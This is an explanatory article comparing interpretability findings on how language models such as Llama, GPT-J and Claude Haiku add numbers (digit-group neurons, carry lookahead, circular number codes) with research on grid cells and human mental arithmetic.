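The researchers first selected neurons whose activity depended on a particular pair of digits, such as the 7 and 1 in the ones column of 347 + 231. Then they replaced some of these neurons' activity on one problem with their activity on another. In their example, the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578, and the group of neurons for the ones column is given the activity it had during 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups work independently, only the last digit should change, making the answer 573.

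The probabilities shifted in the expected direction for every decimal place in the three main models. The share of answers that changed to the intended one ranged from 68.5% for the hundreds digit of sums in Llama 3 8B to 7.5% for the tens digit of differences in the larger Llama 3 70B. In Llama 3 8B, transplanting the ones group sometimes also transferred the other problem's tens digit. The groups are therefore distinct, but either they don't fully control their digits or the researchers didn't identify all the neurons that do.

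The model works on ones, tens and hundreds separately, which sounds a lot like the school method. The main difference is that it handles all the columns at once. This works when nothing carries, and the researchers excluded carries from their main problems.

In a smaller experiment, Baeumel and colleagues transplanted the ones group from 347 + 415, where 7 and 5 make 12, into 347 + 231. If the ones group also sent the carry, the answer should have become 582. But the probability of 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, rose much more than that of 582. They conclude that the model probably works out carries somewhere else.

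They also suggest that Nikankin's heuristics may partly be fragments of these digit groups. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 is in effect a neuron for a 9 in the hundreds place, and they found one in the hundreds group. They found a neuron for even results in the ones group, which fits because the last digit alone determines whether a number is even. The idea doesn't account for the neuron for results between 150 and 180, which depends on the hundreds and tens together and so doesn't belong to any single decimal place.

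### Looking one digit ahead

Carries are hardest for models that write one digit per token, because these models write from left to right while carries move from right to left. Such a model has to write the first digit of the answer to 147 + 255 before the others. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues studied this problem in two such models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and proposed that the models use only the next column to predict a carry.

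In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits add up to 9. A column that adds up to 8 or less never produces a carry, and one that adds up to 10 or more always does. A column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. Here the ones digits add up to 12, so the tens column receives a carry and passes one to the hundreds, making the answer 402. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens columns to predict the first digit can't determine whether it is 3 or 4.

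When adding two numbers, a column's carry is uncertain only if its digits total 9, because it then depends on the carry from the column to the right. With more numbers, the incoming carry can be larger, so more totals are uncertain. The largest possible carry from the ones column when adding *k* numbers is 9*k*/10, rounded down, which is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28. The carry from the ones could bring that total as high as 31, so the tens column may produce a carry of 2 or 3. With four numbers, the carry is uncertain for any total ending in 7, 8 or 9.

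Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model that guesses whenever one-digit lookahead leaves the carry uncertain should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers and 88% with four. Gemma scored between 97% and 98% with two numbers and Mistral between 94% and 98%, and the accuracy of both fell roughly as predicted with more numbers. The close match is a little misleading, because the calculation treats every column total as equally likely. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, more than for any other total. If all digits are equally common, the predictions fall to 95% and 85%. Gemma would then do better than one-digit lookahead allows, perhaps because it also uses some information from the ones column.

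The researchers' other test doesn't depend on this assumption. They compared sets of sums with different patterns of carrying and found that the models had trouble with the first digit when the tens added up to 9, whether or not there was a carry from the ones. The models did well on the other sets, including those with a carry from the tens.

Llama 3, which writes three digits per token, showed the same weakness at the boundary between tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry from the tens reaches the thousands because the hundreds digits add up to 9. Llama 3 often got the thousands digit wrong in such sums. Haiku writes its answer to 36 + 59 as a single token, so it doesn't face this difficulty. All three models in the lookahead study have 7 or 8 billion adjustable numbers, and the researchers leave open whether larger models look further ahead.

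### Where the sum happens, and in what kind of text

A transformer could do part of a calculation at every token. When adding three numbers, for example, it might add the first two at the second number and keep a running total. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested whether Llama 3 8B needs to do this. In the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced each token's activity with its average over many other problems that had the same token in the same place. This left each number's position with no information about the other numbers. They then let the last token receive information from the other tokens for only two layers.

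This stripped-down model solved 99.5% of the three-number problems that the full model had got right, and 85% of the two-number ones. In the two open layers, 5 of the 64 attention heads were enough to keep accuracy above 95% on three-number sums. Some of these heads each picked up one particular number.

So the model doesn't need a running total at the earlier numbers. Mamidanna and colleagues don't rule out that it still adds the numbers one after another, all at the last token, in the layers that follow.

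The stripped-down model could add in phrases such as "The sum of A and B is", but it failed almost completely when the same addition appeared in a story about John's and Jane's cookies or in a line of Python code. The full model got nearly all of these right. It may use entirely different machinery to add in stories and code, or it may add in the same way but need its early layers to find the numbers and determine what to do with them.

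Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons that mattered most in each format. The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and overlapped less as lower-ranked neurons were added. The most important neurons seem to be shared by all three formats, while less important ones are more specialised. The shared neurons were necessary and sufficient for the calculation in the later layers, and they mostly followed the same kind of heuristic in each format.

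The researchers also looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model has one arithmetic circuit, which sometimes fails to reach the right state. They may be right, but the copied activity comes from late in a run that was about to produce the correct answer, so copying it may have supplied the answer instead of repairing the calculation. This objection applies less to the overlap between the lists, which also agrees with Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Haiku's 6-and-9 feature appeared in a citation.

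### Small models that carry exactly

Transformers can learn to carry digits when adding. Nikankin and colleagues mention that researchers have found exact procedures in small models trained on only one kind of arithmetic, but doubt that these findings extend to general language models.

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez trained a single-layer transformer to add numbers of a fixed length. The model processed the digit positions in parallel, adding each pair of digits and checking whether the neighbouring column produced a carry. It made errors on rare sums in which a carry has to pass through several columns that each add up to 9. One-digit lookahead fails on similar sums.

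In later work with Clement Neo, they trained slightly deeper models that also got these sums right, with an accuracy above 99.999%. These models sort columns into three classes: those that always produce a carry, those that never do, and those whose digits add up to 9, which produce a carry only if they receive one. In 147 + 255, the ones column produces a carry and the tens column passes it on, so the first digit of the answer must be 4. The models combine this information before they write the first digit. Engineers build fast adding circuits for computers on the same principle.

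These models carry exactly, but they don't quite follow the school method, because they classify the columns in parallel and write the answer from the left. Not every small model learns to carry. Davide Maltoni and Matteo Ferrara studied one trained on binary arithmetic and concluded that it turns the digits into a quantity, calculates with that quantity and turns the result back into digits. Some networks trained on clock arithmetic instead represent numbers as points on circles.

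The small models show that the transformer design doesn't force a general language model to use heuristics, so training is a more likely cause. A model trained only on sums can reduce its error further by learning to solve the rare ones with long chains of carries. A model trained on all kinds of text rarely sees those, and a collection of rough rules is enough for most of the sums it does see.

### Do the accounts agree?

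None of the studies of general language models found a chain of carries running from right to left within a forward pass. Those that examined the parts of the calculation all found several partial results computed in parallel, some of which concern a single digit. The findings are easier to reconcile than the titles *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and *Language Models Solve Math Digit by Digit* (the second half of the title of *Modular Arithmetic*), which seem to contradict each other.

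Studies of how language models add disagree about how the parts involved fit together. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5% of the neurons in each later layer of Llama 3 8B, while the digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found for addition in the same model took up 60% on average. Much of this difference probably comes from how the teams selected neurons. Nikankin's team kept those with the largest effect on the answer, while Baeumel's team kept any whose activity varied enough with the digits in one column. Each team was also more likely to find the kind of structure it searched for, which was digit groups for Baeumel's team and simple patterns, or heuristics, for Nikankin's.

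The biggest gap in this research is how models handle carries. In Haiku, the rough total makes a separate carry unnecessary. In the Llama models, a mechanism separate from the digit groups seems to compute carries, but nobody has yet traced it in as much detail as the 36 + 59 example. All the general language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may add differently.

Circuit studies have no human participants, so they can't settle how a model's way of adding compares with people's. Nikankin and colleagues, describing the alternative to heuristics, mention "children learning vertical addition", which is the method taught in school. Ameisen and colleagues invite readers to add 36 + 59 in their heads and compare their approach with the model's. This is a better comparison, but it relies on people noticing how they calculate.

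In experiments on Haiku, reversing one set of features made the last digit of the answer wrong but left its rough size intact, and reversing another set did the opposite. This suggests something more reliable to look for in people. If they also work out the last digit and the rough size separately, time pressure or a brain injury might impair one and not the other. If they carry digits in their heads, sums with a carry should take them longer.

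## Numbers as positions on circles

The features in Haiku's trace, such as "ends in 5" and "near 92", describe numbers in terms a person might use. Several other language models represent numbers less familiarly, as positions on a set of circles. This is probably the least human-looking finding about model arithmetic. The best-known study of it is by Kantamneni and Tegmark. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, which helped fund the study, calls the result "genuinely strange" in its summary and contrasts it with people who carry digits, use place values and perhaps count on their fingers. This contrast again uses the school method to represent how people calculate. Whether any brain uses circles in a similar way is a separate question.

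### How the code works

We can place 36 on a dial with ten evenly spaced marks, numbered 0 to 9, by starting at 0 and moving 36 marks round. We stop at 6, the remainder when we divide 36 by 10, so this dial shows only a number's last digit. A dial with two marks shows only whether the number is odd or even. A dial with 100 marks gives every number from 0 to 99 its own place.

A *circular code* represents a number by its positions on several such dials. The number of marks on a dial is its *period*, T. A network can hold the position of a number n as two coordinates, also called Fourier features:

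cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

In language models the usual periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, often with a component that grows linearly with n. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

To add two numbers, turn each dial by the first number and then by the second. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
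| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 (odd) |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | 0 (a multiple of 5) |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | 5 (ends in 5) |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Carries don't pass between the circles. On the circle of ten, adding 6 and 9 goes past 0 to 5, which loses the ten. The circle of 100 still includes that ten because it represents the tens and ones digits together.

The last row already gives the answer, but the other circles are useful because neighbouring numbers on the circle of 100 are only 3.6° apart and a network's activity is never perfectly precise. On the circle of ten, neighbours are 36° apart, so a model can read the last digit much more reliably. As with Haiku's rough and exact paths, an approximate position on the circle of 100 and a last digit of 5 are together enough to identify 95.

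The circles can identify a number only within a limited range. *Position Estimation Based on Grid Cells and Self-Growing Self-Organizing Map*, a paper on navigation, gives the rule, which comes from the Chinese remainder theorem. Remainders identify a whole number uniquely if it is smaller than the least common multiple of the periods. For periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, this multiple is 100, so 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles. Two two-digit numbers can add up to as much as 198, so a model needs something more, such as the straight-line component, to tell such answers apart.

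### The helix and the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for this code in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They focused on GPT-J because its neurons are the simplest to interpret. Its activity for the numbers up to 360 contained patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and a roughly straight-line component. The period of 2 was visible when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, and they treat this kind of analysis as preliminary. They added a period of 100 partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

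The better evidence comes from their interventions. They fitted a formula with nine terms, one for the line and two for each of the four circles, to GPT-J's activity at the first number in a sum. Then they ran the model on a different sum, such as 12 + 59, and replaced its activity at 12 with the activity the formula predicts for 36. If the model uses the helix, its score for the answer 95, which is 36 + 59, should go up.

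Transplanting GPT-J's real activity for the first number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 on average. Transplanting activity computed from the helix formula, which combines circles with a line, raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and a formula with nine powers of the number in place of circles raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activity damaged its addition about as badly as removing all the activity at that point.

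So GPT-J almost certainly uses circles to represent the numbers it is adding. The evidence for how it combines them is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a method called the *Clock*, which earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on clock arithmetic. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. The middle step might rely on a rule from trigonometry, in which a and b are the two angles:

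cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

On the circle of ten, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The rule gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1. This is the cosine of 180°, the position of 5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this multiplication inside GPT-J. Some small networks add on circles by another method, called the Pizza, so finding helices before and after the step doesn't establish what happens in between. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

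The researchers who found the helix also tested why a model would use circles. They fitted a straight line very closely to GPT-J's representations and added numbers by adding distances along it. This method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. A tiny error in distance is enough to produce the wrong number. They compare the circles to people's use of decimal digits instead of slide rules, which also add by distance, and point out that decimal digits are a kind of helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. Their institute's summary instead presented the helix as a contrast with what people do.

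GPT-J's mistakes also fit this code. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly ten, an error that changes a number's position only on the largest circle.

### Six months after August

Earlier research found that language models represent the months as a circle of twelve positions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B nonetheless works out which month comes six months after August by addition, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass.

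They showed this by copying activity between questions. When they copied the relevant part of Llama's activity during "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. When they copied activity from the August question into an unrelated sum, Llama tended to answer 14 and never named a month. The copied activity also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September, so the model had not yet reduced the total to a month at that stage. Even for questions that Llama got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, the copied activity produced the correct total (30) in 63% of tests. In those cases, Llama made its mistake when converting the total to a month (30 to June).

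Sometimes the transplant produced 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds in these questions because the totals are always small. We would expect this error from circles with periods up to 100, because 14 and 114 have the same position on each of them.

Much of the addition happens in a single MLP, in layer 18, and mostly in 28 of its neurons, or 0.2% of them. Silencing those 28 cut Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%. Llama also uses many of the 28 for months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and there is no group for 7 or 12. Each active neuron contributes something like an arrow on its group's circle, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points to the position of the sum. When the researchers silenced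 only the two neurons that deal with odd and even totals, Llama put more probability on the months next to the correct one.

One of their tests is less convincing. They trained simple programs to read the positions on the circles during ordinary addition, then used these programs to change the positions while Llama answered questions about months. For example, changing the total for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers changed as intended, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size. They took this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control the answer. They also did not determine how Llama converts 14 to February, or whether other models do the same.

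In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire asks readers how they would count six months on from August. It suggests that they might recite the months or picture them in a circle, and suspects that whatever they do, Llama does something different. Goodfire has no measurements to support this guess about people. Someone used to writing August as 08 could easily add 6 and subtract 12. With the 24-hour clock, adding 4 to 18 is the obvious way to find the time four hours after 18:00. It is ordinary for a person to convert to a number, add and convert back. Goodfire's other comment, that circles probably seem "an alien solution" for representing numbers, is harder to dismiss.

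### Counting characters

Language models also use curved codes for quantities that don't appear as digits in the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the research on rotating helices that Scott Alexander cited, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate how many characters are already on the line, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Its input contains none of these counts, only tokens of different lengths.

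Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150, as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model broke the line by moving the position along this curve. Some attention heads detect the approaching end of a line by rotating the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads then respond most strongly when only a few characters remain. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a finer estimate of how many characters remain than any one head could.

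This code has little to do with last digits. Gurnee and colleagues explain the twisting as a good way to fit many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. They found ten features that each cover a range of counts, with wider ranges for larger counts. Brains also represent larger numbers less precisely, and the features resemble *place cells*, which fire when an animal is in a particular place. The researchers consider these parallels suggestive but imperfect. People do the task differently, since someone writing a birthday card can see when the line is running out of room.

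### Why models share the same periods

The periods 2, 5 and 10 seem to come from the text that models learn from rather than from the design of transformers, so they may not reflect a way of handling numbers peculiar to machines. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these periods in every trained language model they examined, including several that aren't transformers, and in older systems that only learn a fixed representation for each word. The same periods even appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 more often than numbers such as 47.

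A repeating pattern in a model may therefore reflect only which numbers are common. Fu and colleagues trained several small models on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier could recover a number's last digit from the model's representation of the number. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer. It did no better than guessing on an LSTM, an older kind of network, even though the LSTM had a stronger pattern with a period of 10. The interventions on GPT-J and Llama are important because a pattern alone is weak evidence.

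Fu and colleagues then replaced the numbers in the training text at random, preserving only how common each one was. The transformer still learned the repeating patterns, but the classifier could no longer recover the last digit. Learning a code that the classifier could use required training text in which numbers appeared with their usual surrounding words and numbers.

They also trained transformers only on addition, with numbers written in different bases. In base 10, the models learned to separate numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they did the same with 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, they didn't learn to separate numbers this way, apparently because 16 isn't the product of smaller numbers that share no divisor above 1. The periods in ordinary language models thus come from people's habit of writing numbers in base 10. A person who learns decimal numerals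 has the same reason to pay attention to last digits, whether or not their brain stores numbers on a circle.

### Periodic codes in animal brains

Brains do use periodic codes for location. *Grid cells*, in a region called the entorhinal cortex, each fire when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern across the ground. You can't tell from one cell's firing which of those places the animal is in, just as you can't tell 85 from 95 by the last digit. Different groups of grid cells have patterns with different spacings, and together they can specify a single location.

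*From A to Z*, an article on grid cells and navigation, describes numerical analyses from Ila Fiete's laboratory that found grid cells can work as a *residue number system*. Such a system represents a value by its remainders, as the circular code does. Each new spacing greatly increases the number of locations the cells can distinguish, and under certain assumptions the number is greatest when the spacings have no common factors. Periods of 7, 9 and 10, for example, could distinguish 630 positions. The four periods in GPT-J distinguish only 100, because the smaller ones all divide the largest. The analyses concern how much information grid cells could hold and don't show an animal adding remainders.

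A pattern that repeats in one direction can be wrapped into a circle, and one that repeats in two directions, like a grid cell's, can be wrapped into a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, found this shape in the combined activity of grid cells. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports it even in mice running on a wheel with their heads held still. The cause of the torus is less clear, but di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, found that rhythmic activity in the brain plays a key role in making it appear.

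The torus is the closest match in shape to the models' circles. But Llama also represents the months on a circle, and it doesn't appear to use that circle when it adds six months to August. A shape alone is therefore weak evidence of how a brain calculates.

The fruit fly provides evidence about calculation. A fly doesn't always move in the direction it is facing, so to track its direction of travel it has to combine its heading with its direction of movement relative to its body. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* describes a circuit that does this with four groups of neurons. Researchers can model each group as an arrow whose angle depends on the heading and whose length depends on the movement relative to the body. Another group of neurons adds the arrows, and their sum points in the direction of travel.

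This amounts to adding two angles. If a fly faces 216° and moves at 324° relative to its body, it travels at 540°, or 180°. On the circle of ten, these angles are the positions of 6 and 9, and their sum is the position of 5. The lengths of the arrows supply the sines and cosines of one angle and their directions supply those of the other, so adding the arrows carries out the trigonometric rule that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for GPT-J but couldn't find. Two arrows would be enough mathematically, but the fly has four because these neurons can't signal a negative length.

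Each arrow is a wave of activity across a row of neurons. The wave's height gives the arrow's length, and its position gives the direction. Adding two such waves is equivalent to adding the arrows, as *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* explains. Insects may have wave-shaped activity because it makes this addition easy, but this is still theoretical speculation, according to *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit*.

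A nervous system can therefore add positions on a circle in much the way researchers suspect a language model does. But the fly uses only one circle, and only for navigation, and this circuit doesn't combine several remainders to identify a number.

### Periodic codes in people

Researchers can rarely record human grid cells directly, so they usually use brain scans to look for activity in the entorhinal cortex that rises and falls six times as a person's direction of movement turns through a full circle. How grid cells would produce that signal remains unclear, according to *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* reports such a signal in people who had to predict changing values. That task is closer to arithmetic than physical navigation is, but the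 participants were not adding numbers.

A better-known link between number and space in people is the *mental number line*, on which small numbers lie to the left and large ones to the right. *Motion along the mental number line reveals shared representations* discusses the idea that the brain handles numbers by reusing circuits that first evolved for space. If so, it might have reused a periodic code as well. But that idea concerns the parietal cortex, not the region with the grid cells, and the evidence is for a line rather than a periodic code.

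A brief search of the biomedical database PubMed turned up no study that found a periodic number code in people doing arithmetic. The circular code is therefore the best current candidate for a part of the models' arithmetic that people lack. But brain scans could easily miss such a code because they blend the activity of enormous numbers of cells, whereas researchers can measure and silence every neuron in Llama.

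Recordings from single neurons would be a better test. Researchers have found human neurons that respond most to one particular quantity. A code with a period of ten would require neurons that respond to 6, 16 and 26 but much less to 11, and detecting them would require an experiment that includes numbers above ten. Response times and errors are unlikely to settle how the brain stores a last digit, but they can show whether people work it out separately from the size of the answer.

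## Timing and errors in human mental arithmetic

People show little outward sign of how they add small numbers in their heads, but experimenters can look for clues in how long different sums take. A child who counts everything from one should take longer on 5 + 1 than on 3 + 2, because it requires six counts rather than five. A child who starts at the larger number and counts on should take longer on 3 + 2, which requires two counts rather than one. A child who remembers both answers should take about the same time on each. Errors also give clues to the method. Someone who forgets to carry will answer 85 to 36 + 59, while someone who estimates loosely is more likely to say 93 or 98.

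A *signature* of a method is a pattern in times or errors that it predicts and another method doesn't. Signatures usually show up only in averages over many trials, and two methods sometimes have the same signature. Partly for these reasons, psychologists have argued for fifty years about how people do even the simplest sums.

### Counting and remembering

Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, set out several counting methods as exact models and tested them on first-graders. In 1972 he and John Parkman published an influential follow-up in which children saw sums no larger than 5 + 4 and answered by pressing one of ten buttons, numbered 0 to 9. Their times depended mainly on the smaller of the two numbers, and each extra unit in it added about 410 milliseconds. This is the pattern expected if children start at the larger number and count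 up by the smaller. Ties such as 3 + 3 were an exception, because children answered them quickly whatever their size. Groen and Parkman thought the children remembered these answers instead of counting.

For adults the figure was only 20 milliseconds per unit, which would mean counting fifty numbers a second. Groen and Parkman concluded that adults remember nearly all these answers and count only when memory fails, on about 5% of trials. This is consistent with the adult figure, since 5% of 410 milliseconds is about 20.

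The *problem-size effect* is the rise in times and errors as the numbers get larger, and anyone who thinks adults remember the answers has to explain it. In 1978 Mark Ashcraft and John Battaglia reported that adults' times rose with the square of the sum, which is steeper than counting predicts. Researchers took this to mean that people search a mental table of sums and take longer to reach the larger ones. In *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) point out that the 1978 result came from 12 people, and that the sum and its square rise together so closely that it was hard to tell from the data which one the times followed.

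Other explanations start from childhood, when textbooks give less practice with large sums and children miscount them more often. In 1984, Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager included miscounting in a theory of how children choose strategies. In their theory, memory links each sum to several answers, including wrong ones that the child once reached by miscounting. If the link to one answer is strong enough, the child states that answer. Otherwise, the child counts. Each correct count strengthens the link to the right answer, so the child gradually stops needing to count. In Siegler's later versions, people choose among several strategies according to how fast and accurate each has been.

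Adults still choose among several methods for simple addition. In 1996 Jo-Anne LeFevre and two colleagues asked 16 adults to solve every sum from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 and say how they had done each one. Excluding ties such as 6 + 6, they reported remembering more than 80% of the small sums but only 47% of those above ten. For the rest they used slower methods, such as turning 6 + 7 into 6 + 6 + 1, which caused most of the problem-size effect. The sample was small, and people can be wrong about how they calculate.

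People may therefore rely less on a memorised addition table than the comparison with Claude's lookup features suggests. The adults in LeFevre's study said they remembered larger sums, such as 6 + 9, only about half the time. Even a person who follows the carrying procedure may get the 15 by a shortcut, such as 6 + 10 − 1.

### Counting too fast to notice

Some psychologists doubt that adults recall the answers to even the smallest sums from memory. Michel Fayol and Catherine Thevenot found in 2012 that adults solved additions faster when the plus sign appeared 150 milliseconds before the numbers, but an early sign didn't help with multiplication. They argued that the plus sign sets off a general procedure, probably a very fast form of counting, since nobody can recall the answer to 3 + 2 before seeing the numbers.

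Barrouillet and Thevenot then analysed the times of 91 adults on the 16 sums from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4, with six trials of each. Times for sums other than ties rose by about 20 milliseconds per unit of the sum, from 676 milliseconds for 1 + 2 to 752 for 3 + 4. The rise was steeper (26 milliseconds per unit) for people with a poorer working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, and shallower (8) for those with a better one. Barrouillet and Thevenot suggest that practice turns counting into a rapid scan along a mental sequence of numbers, and that people notice only the result and so believe they remembered it.

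In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet tested 90 adults on all 81 addition problems from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. They focused on 51 people who said they remembered practically all the small answers. When the two numbers were different and neither exceeded 4, response times rose by 46 milliseconds for each unit of the total. Times didn't rise with the total for problems that included a number above 4 and had totals from 7 to 10, excluding ties and problems with a 1, which the researchers treated separately. They attribute the boundary at 4 to a limit of about four items that a person can attend to at once.

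Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, reanalysed these results and defended the view that adults recall simple sums from memory. If people count through both numbers, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long, but people answered 1 + 4 faster by 48 milliseconds. They also found that times rose in almost a straight line up to a sum of 8, continuing past the supposed boundary. They excluded sums to 9 and 10 because sums to 10 are unusually familiar and may make neighbouring sums easier. A theory in which similar sums interfere with each other in memory predicted the times for the smallest sums well.

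Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) reply in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?* that the boundary disappears only because Chen and Campbell left those sums out. When they removed only the sums to 10, times for the larger numbers stayed flat. They don't address the comparison of 1 + 4 with 2 + 3, but in the 2013 data those two pairs averaged 720 and 711 milliseconds, about as close as the counting theory requires. The objection based on that comparison therefore holds for one set of data but not the other.

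Studies of children have not settled the dispute. Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues, including Thevenot, scanned 128 people aged 8 and over for *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023). A brain region that responded to problem size in the youngest children responded more strongly with age, but only for numbers up to 4, as one would expect if counting became automatic instead of being replaced by memory. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, found a problem-size effect at both ages for all sums except ties. They think this favours memory, because the counting theory treats the smallest sums as a special case. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023), in *The development of simple addition problem solving in children*, take a middle position, that the method depends on the child's expertise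 and the size of the problem.

The outcome of this argument matters less for the comparison with language models than its intensity suggests. The claim of unconscious counting covers only numbers up to 4, so it doesn't apply to 6 + 9. Neither side is describing the school method, which applies only when there is a second column.

### Checking a sum without doing it

In many experiments, people see a completed sum, such as 4 + 3 = 9, and judge whether it is right. Ashcraft and Battaglia's participants rejected wrong answers faster when the answers were far off, which psychologists call the *split effect*. If people always worked out the answer and then compared it with the printed one, the size of the error should make little difference. Zbrodoff and Logan (2000) list the split effect among several signs that people can judge an equation as a whole without producing the true answer.

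Another of these signs is the *parity effect*, which Krueger and Hallford described in their 1984 paper *Why 2 + 2 = 5 Looks So Wrong*. A sum is even if both numbers are even or both are odd, and odd otherwise. People rejected wrong answers faster when the answers broke this rule.

A person checking 36 + 59 can reject 25 by a rough sense of size and 94 by parity, because an even number plus an odd number is odd. Neither check rules out 97, which is odd and close to the correct answer, 95. Parity also doesn't rule out 85, the answer a person gets by forgetting to carry.

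Using parity to check a sum is the nearest human parallel to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, which combines the answer's rough size with its last digit. Claude, however, is producing an answer rather than checking one. Parity is also a much weaker clue than the last digit. Odd numbers are two apart, so someone who knew only that the answer was odd would need an estimate within 1 of it, rather than the 5 that is enough when the last digit is known, and would already have almost finished the sum.

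There is also little evidence for the parity effect in addition problems. *The Odd-Even Effect in Addition* describes Krueger and Hallford's study as the only earlier one to look for it there. The evidence from multiplication is stronger. For example, *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* says that people reject 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22. The two effects don't establish that anyone combines size and parity in a single judgement, since either clue alone can reveal a wrong answer.

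People may also form a rough estimate when they produce an answer. *Looking into the Calculating Mind* (Goettfried and Zamarian, 2025), a review of eye-tracking research, describes an experiment in which people solved sums such as 53 + 16 aloud and then located the answer on a line from 0 to 100. Their first glance at the line erred in a different direction from their later ones. The experimenters attributed this to a quick, rough anticipation of the result, followed by a correction. A separate sense of size would also fit Stanislas Dehaene's triple-code model, in which people hold numbers as digits, as words and as approximate quantities. But the glances came after people had spoken the answer, so they can't establish that the estimate helped to produce it.

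### Adding 36 and 59 in the head

Adults describe several ways of adding two-digit numbers without paper. All of these give 95, but different sums should make each of them hard.

| Method | Steps for 36 + 59 | Harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one number whole | 36 + 50 = 86, then 86 + 9 = 95 | The last step crosses a ten |
| Split both numbers | 30 + 50 = 80 and 6 + 9 = 15, then 80 + 15 = 95 | The ones add up to ten or more |
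| Round and correct | 36 + 60 = 96, then 96 − 1 = 95 | Neither number is close to a round one |
| School method, in the head | 6 + 9 = 15, keep 5 and carry 1, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 | A column adds up to ten or more |

Rounding looks most like Claude's rough path, which also treats 59 as a number near 60. But a person who rounds knows that 60 is exactly one too many and subtracts one afterwards, whereas Claude uses the last digit to correct its estimate.

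Splitting both numbers into tens and ones is close to the school method because it uses the same column sums, but a person can start with the tens and doesn't have to carry a digit. If the tens add up to 80 and the ones to 15, a person who starts with the tens knows after the first step that the answer is at least 80, and then adds 15 as a whole number.

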